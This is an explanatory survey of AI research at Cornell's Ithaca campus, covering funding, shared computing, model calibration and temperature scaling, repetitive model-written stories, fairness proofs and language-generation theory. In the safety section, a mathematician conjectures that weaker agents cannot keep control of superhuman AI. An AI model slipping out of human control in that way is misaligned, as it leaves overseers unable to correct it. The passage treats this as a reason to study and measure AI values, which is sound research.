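# AI and machine-learning research at Cornell University's Ithaca campus

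## Who does AI research in Ithaca, and how it is organised

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) research at Cornell University's main campus in Ithaca, New York, comes from three units. The Department of Computer Science and the Department of Information Science belong to the Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science (Cornell Bowers). The School of Operations Research and Information Engineering (ORIE), which studies how to make good decisions under uncertainty, belongs to the engineering college. Researchers in other fields also contribute, and a mathematician does the Ithaca work that deals most directly with AI alignment.

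### One department on two campuses

Cornell Bowers only recently became a full college. It gained the power to grant degrees in December 2025, according to Concordia's *Kavita Bala*, a profile of Cornell's provost. Its third department is Statistics and Data Science. WordDisk's *Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science* lists 62 full-time faculty in Computer Science in 2022, 42 in Information Science and 18 in Statistics and Data Science.

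In the 2022 count, 49 of those 62 computer scientists worked in Ithaca and 13 in New York City, where the university runs a second campus, Cornell Tech. The two sites share one Computer Science department but hire separately. Cornell University (2025) advertised several professorships in Ithaca, with particular emphasis on AI and computer systems. Those hired would join the shared department but teach and do research in Ithaca, and anyone who wanted a New York post had to apply separately. An affiliation of "Cornell University" on a paper therefore does not show which campus the author works at.

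### The main groups, by problem

Kilian Weinberger, a professor of computer science, works on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. ELICSIR's *Kilian Weinberger* also lists autonomous vehicles and learning with limited resources as his subjects. Many neural networks are classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. A classifier usually attaches a probability, called its confidence, to its answer. Weinberger co-wrote the 2017 study of whether this confidence can be trusted.

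Thorsten Joachims holds posts in Computer Science and Information Science and has been at Cornell since 2001, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Thorsten Joachims*. He studies how a system can learn from what its users do, such as which search results they click. His work centres on policies, the rules that determine what a system shows or does in each situation, such as which pages a search engine puts at the top.

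Jon Kleinberg studies the theory of algorithms and their effects on society. He has proved results about conflicts between definitions of fairness and, more recently, about what a machine can learn to generate from examples alone. The more recent work is relevant to language models, which are trained to continue text and form the basis of chatbots. Language models can produce hallucinations, which are fluent but false or invalid outputs.

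David Mimno also works on text, from statistical methods for finding themes in large archives to language models. A raw language model only predicts what text comes next. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a later round of training that often relies on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Cornell researchers have tested how varied language models' stories are.

In ORIE, Peter Frazier studies how to choose the next experiment when each one is slow or expensive. ScholarLink's *Dr. Peter Frazier* mentions applications to pricing at Uber and to a large COVID-19 testing programme. Computer Science has an older tradition of research on reasoning. Bart Selman became known for fast methods of checking whether a large set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and Joseph Halpern developed formal definitions of causation, which he then used to define harm and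 blame.

### The AI Initiative, its grants and its donors

The Cornell AI Initiative connects these groups with the rest of the university. It began in 2021, while Kavita Bala, a computer-vision researcher, was dean of Cornell Bowers. Bala became provost in January 2025 and still has a leading role in it. Joachims directs the initiative and is also vice provost for AI strategy, as the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Cornell sets five AI summits, with public talks planned for Ithaca community* (2026). The initiative partly funds those summits, which are multiday meetings between Cornell faculty and outside experts. The January 2027 summit is about combining AI with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a program or a result is correct.

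Its newest scheme, the AI & Society Seed Grants, opened on 1 October 2026, and on 3 December the university announced ten winning projects. The grants are $25,000 for pilot studies, workshops and new collaborations, and $65,000 for data collection and for preparing bids to larger funders (*Cornell awards AI seed grants to 10 research projects*, 2026). Natalie Bazarova, who leads the initiative's research work, wants the grants to bring different fields together. Rene Kizilcec of Information Science will work with employers to test whether simulated job tasks give a fairer picture of how applicants work with AI. Angelique Taylor, who is at Cornell Tech, will ask hospital leaders, staff and patients how to introduce AI and robots safely. The university's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, includes the "intentional non-use" of AI in the programme's scope, so a project may conclude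 that an institution should not use AI.

The ten grants together can total at most $650,000. That autumn, the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computing research, awarded more than fifteen times as much, $10 million over several years, to a single team led by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, whose members include Jon Kleinberg and Bazarova. The team plans to build software that lets a community set rules for the AI systems taking part in its discussions. According to *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026), it also plans a benchmark that outsiders could use to check whether a system's actions match its declared behaviour. So far the team has built prototypes and interviewed prospective users.

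Two private gifts pay for young researchers. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg L.P., gave $10.5 million over five years for 25 two-year postdoctoral posts across the two campuses, according to Empire AI's *No better way to turbo-charge a research program*. Josh Kulkin's gift supports a companion programme, the Foundational AI Fellows, for work on the foundations of machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Cornell University invited applications to both programmes at once and made its first offers in January 2026 (*Empire AI Fellows Program*, 2025). Fellows must live where their mentor works. Mentors may come from Cornell Bowers or from any department at Cornell Tech, which appears to exclude ORIE's faculty in Ithaca.

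Cornell also uses the title "AI fellow" for people who will work on the university's own administration. A $1.25 million gift from James and Rebecca Morgan will bring in six to eight of these early-career fellows a year, according to *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift*.

Federal support became harder to count on. In *Koretzky named Cornell research leader*, Bala speaks of "significant unpredictability in our relations with the federal government" during 2025. Gary Koretzky, who took charge of the university's research office that February, started programmes to help faculty find other sources of money. But that year his office also supported a new programme linking AI with materials science, with funds from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computing research. It is unclear whether AI research in Ithaca lost funding overall,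 or how much.

### Empire AI, the shared computer

Modern AI experiments need large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, and few universities can buy enough of them alone. New York State is addressing this through Empire AI, a consortium with more than $500 million in public and private money and a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Cornell was one of seven founding members, and SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) lists ten members.

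The consortium is building its computer in three stages. Alpha began operating in 2024 and now has 24 machines with eight GPUs each, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. Beta, a $40 million system with 288 newer GPUs, came fully online in August 2026. SUNY says Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them. More than 300 projects were already waiting to use Beta.

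The consortium divides computing time among its members in "service units". According to Harrison (2025), in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*, an hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. The two systems supply about 6.3 million units a year, and each institution receives 0.7 million. If Cornell used its whole share on Beta, it could keep about 40 GPUs running around the clock (700,000 units, divided by two, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). The true share may be slightly smaller, because 0.7 million is a ninth of the total and the consortium now has ten members.

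Those 40 GPUs have to serve every field at the university that wants them. Harrison assumes, as an example, 35 projects at each institution, which would give the average project the equivalent of 2.3 of Alpha's older GPUs for a year. That is enough to test existing models or train small ones, but far too little to train a model that competes with those of the leading companies.

The third stage, Gamma, should be on a different scale, though its expected date keeps changing. In August 2025 Harrison expected it to start work around June 2027. A year later SUNY expected the building to be finished by the end of 2027. Officials did not break ground until 19 November 2026, and University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the opening date.

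### Who works on safety

Cornell's clearest institutional tie to AI safety is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the University of Maryland leads and of which Cornell is one of four main academic members. TRAILS began in May 2023 with $20 million from the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024 it gave five projects a total of $685,000, according to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*. One project pairs Valerie Reyna of Cornell with David Broniatowski of George Washington University to study how people interpret false health advice from chatbots, and whether they trust it more or less than the same kind of information from a person.

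Alignment is a narrower subject, the attempt to make AI systems act on the goals and values people want them to have. A search found no dedicated alignment centre at Cornell. New York's new state-backed centre for independent study of advanced AI is at Binghamton University. It is planned to have more than 80 scientists, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

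In Ithaca, a student group and a mathematics professor, Lionel Levine, work on AI alignment. The Cornell AI Alignment Club runs an introductory fellowship and a technical reading group, supports students' own research, and canvassed for the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records a grant of $342,645 for Levine's alignment work.

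Levine and four Cornell co-authors have built *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025), a test of models' values. Nobody has an answer key for a quality like kindness, so the researchers have models judge one another. They start with a list of criteria, called a constitution, and a set of questions from Reddit. Two models answer the same question, and a third compares the answers against the constitution without being told which models wrote them. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers record a tie if its two verdicts contradict each other.

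About 30,000 such comparisons go into a statistical model, which produces a table of trust. The entry $T_{ij}$ stands for how far judge $i$ trusts model $j$, and each judge's entries add up to one. The score $t_j$ of each model then has to satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}.$$

A model scores well if judges that score well themselves rate it highly. Each score therefore depends on the others, but only one set of scores that adds up to 1 solves all the equations together. Google's PageRank used the same mathematics to rank web pages by the links between them. The weighting relies on the assumption that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of others. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness and less certain for plain speaking.

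In the talk *Measuring AI Values*, Levine (2026) described a check that used questions with right answers. Fifteen models judged one another on 448 graduate-level science questions without the answer key, and the resulting ranking came close to the true one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). This is good evidence that the mathematics works where better models can recognise better answers. It is weaker evidence about values, because models with similar training may share a blind spot that a vote among them would not expose. Human judges differed from the models about as much as the models differed from each other, which somewhat reduces this concern.

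Another experiment gave five models five personas each. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. Levine reads the 21% as a sign that models have a character that persists across prompts. The 79% matters more to anyone choosing a model from a ranking, because a short instruction changed the score much more than switching models did.

EigenBench measures average behaviour, so it is the wrong tool for finding rare, catastrophic failures. Levine does not present it as a solution to alignment. He argues that companies are trying to make AI do what its developers intend, and that even if they succeed, they will not have settled whose intentions count. He would prefer countries to agree not to build superhuman AI, and thinks measuring values is necessary whether or not they do. As part of his case, he conjectures that weaker agents cannot keep control of agents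 that surpass them in every respect.

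## Experiments on trained models: calibration and repetitive stories

Cornell's most influential experiment on the reliability of AI tested whether classifiers' confidence scores matched their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the most accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, and that a single fitted number could correct most of the problem. Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger wrote the paper while at Cornell. The networks they tested are now old, but their definitions and remedy are still in use.

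### Defining and measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the true answer. Perfect calibration then means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

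Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

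Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 65% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 10%.

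Calibration matters most when something else can take over from the model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure. Calibration also matters in debates about fairness, because a model generally can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups.

### What went with overconfidence in 2017

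In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-way choices. Guo and colleagues later compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network based on a 1998 design, misclassified 44.92% of the test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. The newer ResNet-110, with 110 layers, misclassified 27.83%, but its ECE was 16.53%.

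The full study covered six image datasets and four document-classification tasks, using 15 bins throughout. Most networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. For each dataset, the researchers fitted their corrections on a validation set of labelled examples that had not been used to train the network's weights, then measured the result on separate test data. For CIFAR-100, they used 45,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 10,000 test images.

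To investigate the overconfidence, they changed one feature of a network at a time. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, even well past the point where accuracy was best. They write that they "cannot claim causality", although their conclusion refers to "strong effects". Changing one feature at a time gives better evidence than comparing finished models that differ in many ways, but it doesn't explain why each feature matters.

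Their explanation starts with the negative log-likelihood, the loss that training minimises. For each example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident. On new images that extra confidence is often misplaced, and confident mistakes produce a high loss.

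The training record of one ResNet on CIFAR-100 fits this account. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same test images rose. Its predictions were becoming more accurate, but the probabilities it assigned to them were getting worse.

One architecture in the study was DenseNet, the best-known design from Weinberger's group. Gao Huang, Zhuang Liu, Weinberger and Laurens van der Maaten published it in 2017. Within each block of a DenseNet, every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

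### Temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before this step:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If the raw scores are 4, 2 and 0, the top category gets a probability of 87% at $T=1$, which leaves the network as it was. At $T=2$ the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the top category's probability drops to 67%, but it still ranks first. The order of the categories never changes, because the ratio between the probabilities of categories $j$ and $k$ is $e^{(z_j - z_k)/T}$, which for any positive $T$ is above 1 exactly when $z_j$ is larger than $z_k$. The model's answer and accuracy therefore stay the same.

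To choose $T$, the researchers freeze the network and minimise its loss on the validation set. Setting the derivative with respect to $1/T$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k q_{i,k}\, z_{i,k},$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $i$. The left side adds up the scores of the right answers. The right side is the total one would expect if the model's probabilities were true. An overconfident model has too large a total on the right, and raising $T$ brings it down. Guo and colleagues also proved that, among all probabilities that satisfy this balance, temperature scaling gives the most uncertain ones, in the sense of having the highest entropy. It therefore adds no confidence beyond what the balance requires.

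They knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. They also prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores is sure to leave every answer unchanged. They warn that if the model gets every validation example right, the fitting procedure pushes $T$ towards zero and makes the model even more confident, which is dangerous when the validation set is small.

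The table compares temperature scaling with the best of five other methods in Guo and colleagues' tests. Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin on the validation set. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each category.

| Network and dataset | Wrong answers | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
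| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% (vector scaling) |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 22.57% | 6.28% | 1.99% | 2.24% (vector scaling) |
| ResNet-50, Stanford Cars | 14.28% | 4.30% | 2.35% | 1.74% (histogram binning) |
| Three-layer text network, 20 News | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 3.60% (histogram binning) |
| Three-layer text network, Reuters | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% (vector scaling) |

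Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling outperformed all other methods on the image tasks, but it had the lowest ECE in only 10 of the 15 combinations of network and image dataset. Stanford Cars is one of the exceptions. The case for temperature scaling is still strong, because the other methods had drawbacks that ECE does not measure. Histogram binning can change the model's answers, and on ImageNet it raised DenseNet-161's error from 22.57% to 48.32%.

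More flexible corrections could also make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which lets each category's score affect every other's, has 10,100 numbers to fit when there are 100 categories. Fitted on only 5,000 validation images, it raised ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Vector scaling can adjust each category separately, but its fitted adjustments were nearly identical. The networks' overconfidence was mostly a single error of scale, so one number was enough to correct it.

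A model with a low average calibration error can still be badly calibrated in one bin. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 10.37% to 1.18%, but the gap in the worst bin only fell from 21.52 to 19.4 percentage points. The authors warn that this worst-case figure depends heavily on how the bins are drawn. It is still the figure that matters to someone who acts only on predictions in that range.

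### Later tests on image models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that more accurate models were not generally worse calibrated, although the 2017 results had seemed to imply they would be. Some of the most accurate newer families, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. Pretraining on up to 300 times as much data made no consistent difference to calibration. The researchers suspect that architecture matters most, though they did not isolate which part of it.

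Their study also showed that ECE depends on the number of bins, which makes it less reliable. With too few bins, overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out, and the ECE comes out too low. It comes out too high when there are so many bins that each holds only a few predictions, because chance alone then creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, particularly for less accurate models. In one family of networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Small differences in ECE between models, including some of those in the table above, therefore deserve little weight.

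ECE can also give a good score to a model whose confidence doesn't help users tell which answers need checking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. The paper contrasts ECE with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

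Temperature scaling also assumes that new data will resemble the validation data. This is a more serious problem for safety, because a system's confidence tends to be less reliable in unusual situations, when people most need a warning. Minderer and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then tested the models on versions with blur, pixelation and other damage. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, although more slowly for Vision Transformers than for most other families. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) had found that methods that improve calibration on familiar data do not necessarily improve it on unfamiliar data.

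Good calibration also doesn't make up for lower accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate model with a better-calibrated one in a setting where models could pass uncertain cases to a person for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless it passed on more than about 70% of cases. The models differed by 8 percentage points in accuracy but only 0.9 in ECE, so a badly miscalibrated model could give a different result.

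### Language models before and after post-training

In language models, overconfidence appears mainly after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this stage, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy improved, but post-training and the chat format together raised ECE by an average of 15.8 percentage points, of which post-training accounted for 13.1. The smallest Gemma model's ECE rose from 6.2% to 42.1%. These figures are not comparable with those from 2017, because the 2026 study scored the model's confidence in all four options, not just the one it chose.

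They also found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own. Moving the same answer into the user's message lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked the model for its confidence. This improved calibration without retraining.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same open question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, models without post-training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. The paper proposes that this is because a simple adjustment would lower a miscalibrated model's loss on new text, and ordinary training finds such adjustments. Post-training that maximises a reward or a preference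 does not push models towards calibration in the same way. In one line of models, training on example answers did little damage to calibration, which broke down only after training on people's preferences between answers.

This is compatible with the 2017 account, in which the ordinary training loss drove overconfidence. Guo and colleagues' networks had little left to learn from their training images, so further training lowered the training loss but raised the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies to models for which that has not happened. Their theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, because it cannot estimate at the outset how likely it is to reach each answer. Such reasoning did break calibration on mathematics problems, and models without post-training became underconfident.

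The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of models on three sets of questions. Calibration based on the models' internal probabilities was worse after post-training in all nine comparisons. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number, calibration improved in six. Stated confidence was often still poorly calibrated. For example, one model's ECE for stated confidence fell from 59.1% to 47.0%.

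Temperature scaling remains a common remedy for miscalibration in language models, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). But it corrects internal probabilities, and most chatbot users see only the model's words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did, and showed that post-training made calibration worse.

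### Lighthouses and the loss of variety

Post-training can make a model's writing less varied as well as inflate its confidence. In all nine of Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons, post-training made a model's five explanations of the same answer more alike, but this increase in similarity did not reliably correlate with the change in confidence.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Sil Hamilton, a doctoral student, and David Mimno of Information Science gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, whose makers publish its training data. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5% a character called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno used a statistical procedure to identify 11 especially common names, jobs and places, and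 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them.

According to Hamilton and Mimno's counts, at most 1.4% of 272,600 amateur stories on Reddit contain any of the 11 words, even though some of the words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary. The comparison favors the human writers because they were responding to a great variety of prompts.

The word counts show more variety in the models' stories than Hamilton described. *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) quotes Hamilton as saying, "They all tend to write the exact same one." All four models used lighthouses heavily, but each tended to use different names. Elias appeared mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude rarely used any of the three, but it gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

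Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo's training data for the source. The 11 words were rare in the web text from its first stage of training. Of the 78,958 stories in post-training, only 3,053, about 4%, contained any of the words. (The paper's breakdown by stage adds up to 3,010, which is also about 4%.) About 59,000 of the stories came from WildChat or from datasets based on it. Cornell researchers helped build WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Many of the post-training stories were fan fiction or had adult content, which OLMo seldom writes.

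The words were more common in the later and smaller parts of post-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories that OLMo learned to imitate directly, 8.0% of the preferred stories in its preference data, and 10.9% of those in the final stage, reinforcement learning. This suggests that a small set of preferences can outweigh a much larger body of examples. If so, how often something appears in a training set is a poor predictor of what a model will do, and developers who audit their data would need to check the smallest parts most carefully.

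The study does not establish this, because Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the lighthouse stories, which would be the direct test. They suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material and towards the safest stories left, but they leave that for future work. They could inspect the training data of only one of the four models, and all the stories were in English. The main experiment used small models and very short prompts, although they report similar behaviour in larger models and with more detailed requests.

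Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, provide some of the missing evidence. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 44 prompts that people had answered on Reddit. Human judges then read a story by one model and decided whether a person's story or a different model's story was closer to it. They chose the model's story 91% of the time. So the similarity between models' stories extends to large models, and it persists when people and models are given the same prompts.

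Thennal and Hatzel also compared versions of OLMo saved at different stages of post-training. The version saved before preference training produced the most varied stories of all ten models, which fits Hamilton and Mimno's suspicion about the later stages. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words when generating text, did little to increase variety. Mattei and Loureiro likewise dispute the common belief that a higher temperature makes generated text more diverse.

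## Proofs about fairness, language generation and choosing experiments

Experiments like these can show that today's models are badly calibrated or that their stories lack variety, but not whether a better method would avoid the problem. Jon Kleinberg and his collaborators have used proofs to answer some questions of that kind, first about risk scores and later about generating text.

### Three standards of fairness that conflict

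Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, took up a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan were at Cornell and Sendhil Mullainathan was at Harvard. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the tool's errors were lopsided. Black defendants were more likely to get a score that was too high, and white defendants one that was too low. Defenders of the tool answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two sides were using different standards of fairness, which the paper turns into three conditions:

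- Calibration, checked separately in each group.
- Equal average scores, across the two groups, for people who have the outcome.
- Equal average scores, across the two groups, for people who do not.

The proof that they conflict is short. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Let $x$ be the average score of those who have it and $y$ the average score of those who don't. If ten people have a score of 30% and the scores are calibrated, three of them have the outcome, which is also what their ten scores add up to. The same holds at every score, so the average score across the whole group must equal the base rate:

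$$px + (1-p)y = p.$$

The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the equation becomes $y = 1-x$ for the first group and $y = (1-x)/4$ for the second. Both can hold only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Prediction must then be perfect, with everyone who has the outcome getting a score of 100% and everyone else getting 0%. Any two different base rates lead to the same result.

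Real scores are imperfect, so at least one condition has to fail. If people who have the outcome score 70% on average in both groups, calibration requires people without it to average 30% in the first group and 7.5% in the second. People who will never be arrested again are then rated, on average, four times as risky in the first group as in the second.

The theorem applies whether an algorithm or a human judge assigns the scores. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up. They also take the recorded outcomes as given. In the COMPAS case the outcome is a new arrest, so a difference in base rates could partly reflect how the police treat the two groups, and the theorem can't be used to tell whether it does.

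In *On Fairness and Calibration*, a paper written entirely at Cornell, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved that calibrated scores can sometimes satisfy one of the two equal-average conditions, or one weighted mix of them. Satisfying two such constraints at once again requires perfect prediction. Meeting even one requires making the scores worse for the group they serve better. The method picks members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but become less informative to a court or a doctor.

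In the group with a 20% base rate, people without the outcome have an average score of 7.5%. Suppose the average for such people in the other group is 15%. Giving a random 60% of the first group a flat score of 20% closes this gap, but it also lowers the average for people in that group who do have the outcome from 70% to 40%. The average for people with the outcome in the other group is 85%, so the gap between them grows from 15 percentage points to 45.

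If people without the outcome averaged 30% in the other group, as in the earlier example, even a flat 20% for everyone would not be enough. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with the COMPAS data and could not equalise false positives while keeping the scores calibrated. On income data, they could equalise one type of error between men and women, but this widened the gap in the other. Only a heart-disease dataset allowed calibrated scores and equal weighted errors with little loss, because the two groups' weighted errors were already almost equal.

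They also proved that no other calibrated method can reach the same equality with fewer errors unless the original scores can be improved. The better remedy is therefore to improve those scores by collecting more data or more informative measurements about the group whose predictions are worse.

### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg's later proofs concern a simplified version of what language models do. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), which Kleinberg wrote with Mullainathan, by then at the University of Chicago, treats it as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. An opponent picks a language from a possibly infinite list, which the algorithm is also given. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all. After each string, the algorithm produces one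 of its own. It succeeds if, from some step onwards, every string it produces belongs to the language and hasn't yet been revealed by the opponent. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its strings are correct.

In an older version of the game, the algorithm must name the language. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists of candidate languages make it possible. For example, suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every starting point, the integers from there upwards. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "everything from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do in case that is the answer. The opponent then reveals −1 and carries on upwards until the algorithm guesses "everything from −1 upwards", and so on. If this continues forever, the true language is the set of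 all integers, but the algorithm never settles on that answer.

Producing valid strings is easier, because the algorithm can succeed without identifying the language. Suppose each candidate language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the opponent has shown 12, 24 and 36. The language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. The number 48 belongs to all six, so it is a safe answer. But if the language is the multiples of 2, an algorithm that only produces multiples of 12 never produces five-sixths of it.

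This toy family is easier than the general case. The opponent must eventually reveal the smallest number in the language, and from then on the algorithm can guess the language correctly. The remaining candidates also always have a new number in common. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a list for which this fails, where each language is an evenly spaced sequence of integers plus any finite set of extra numbers. Every number the opponent has shown so far might be an extra, so no new number is certain to be valid.

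Their general method works without certainty about which language the opponent chose. At step $t$, the algorithm looks at the first $t$ languages on the list and crosses out any that lack a string the opponent has shown. Of the remaining languages, it keeps those that lie entirely inside every remaining language earlier on the list. Each language it keeps therefore lies inside the one before, and the algorithm produces a new string from the innermost.

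Suppose the true language is 50th on the list. Each of the 49 before it either contains the whole true language or lacks one of its strings, which the opponent will eventually reveal. After finitely many steps, only the earlier languages that contain the true language are left. From then on the algorithm always keeps the true language, so the innermost language it keeps is either the true language or a part of it. The algorithm then makes no more mistakes, although it can never determine when it has reached this point.

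### How much of the language the algorithm covers

This method achieves validity by giving up breadth. The innermost language can keep shrinking until the algorithm produces only a vanishing share of the valid strings. The paper compares the early mistakes to hallucination and the later shrinking to "mode collapse", in which a model's outputs cover only a small part of what is possible. The lighthouse stories are a milder case of mode collapse.

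Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked whether the loss of breadth is unavoidable. Fan Wei is at Duke University. They list the strings of the true language $K$ in a fixed order, $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, and look at what share of the first $N$ the algorithm ever produces. If $O$ is the set of all its outputs, the lower density is

$$\liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \ldots, k_N\}|}{N},$$

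the lowest level to which that share keeps returning as $N$ grows. The order matters, because it determines which strings count as early or important, as *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains.

They found an algorithm that always reaches a lower density of at least 1/8 and still eventually stops making mistakes. A second paper, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025), raised the guarantee to 1/2. This is the best possible, because even if the algorithm knew the language from the start, the opponent could get to about half the strings first. The paper also lets the opponent hold back part of the language for ever. If the revealed part has a lower density of $\alpha$, the algorithm can still guarantee $\alpha/2$.

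The first paper left open whether an algorithm could do better if it never stopped making mistakes but made them less and less often. Three papers from 2026, none with a Cornell author, show that the answer depends on how the problem is defined.

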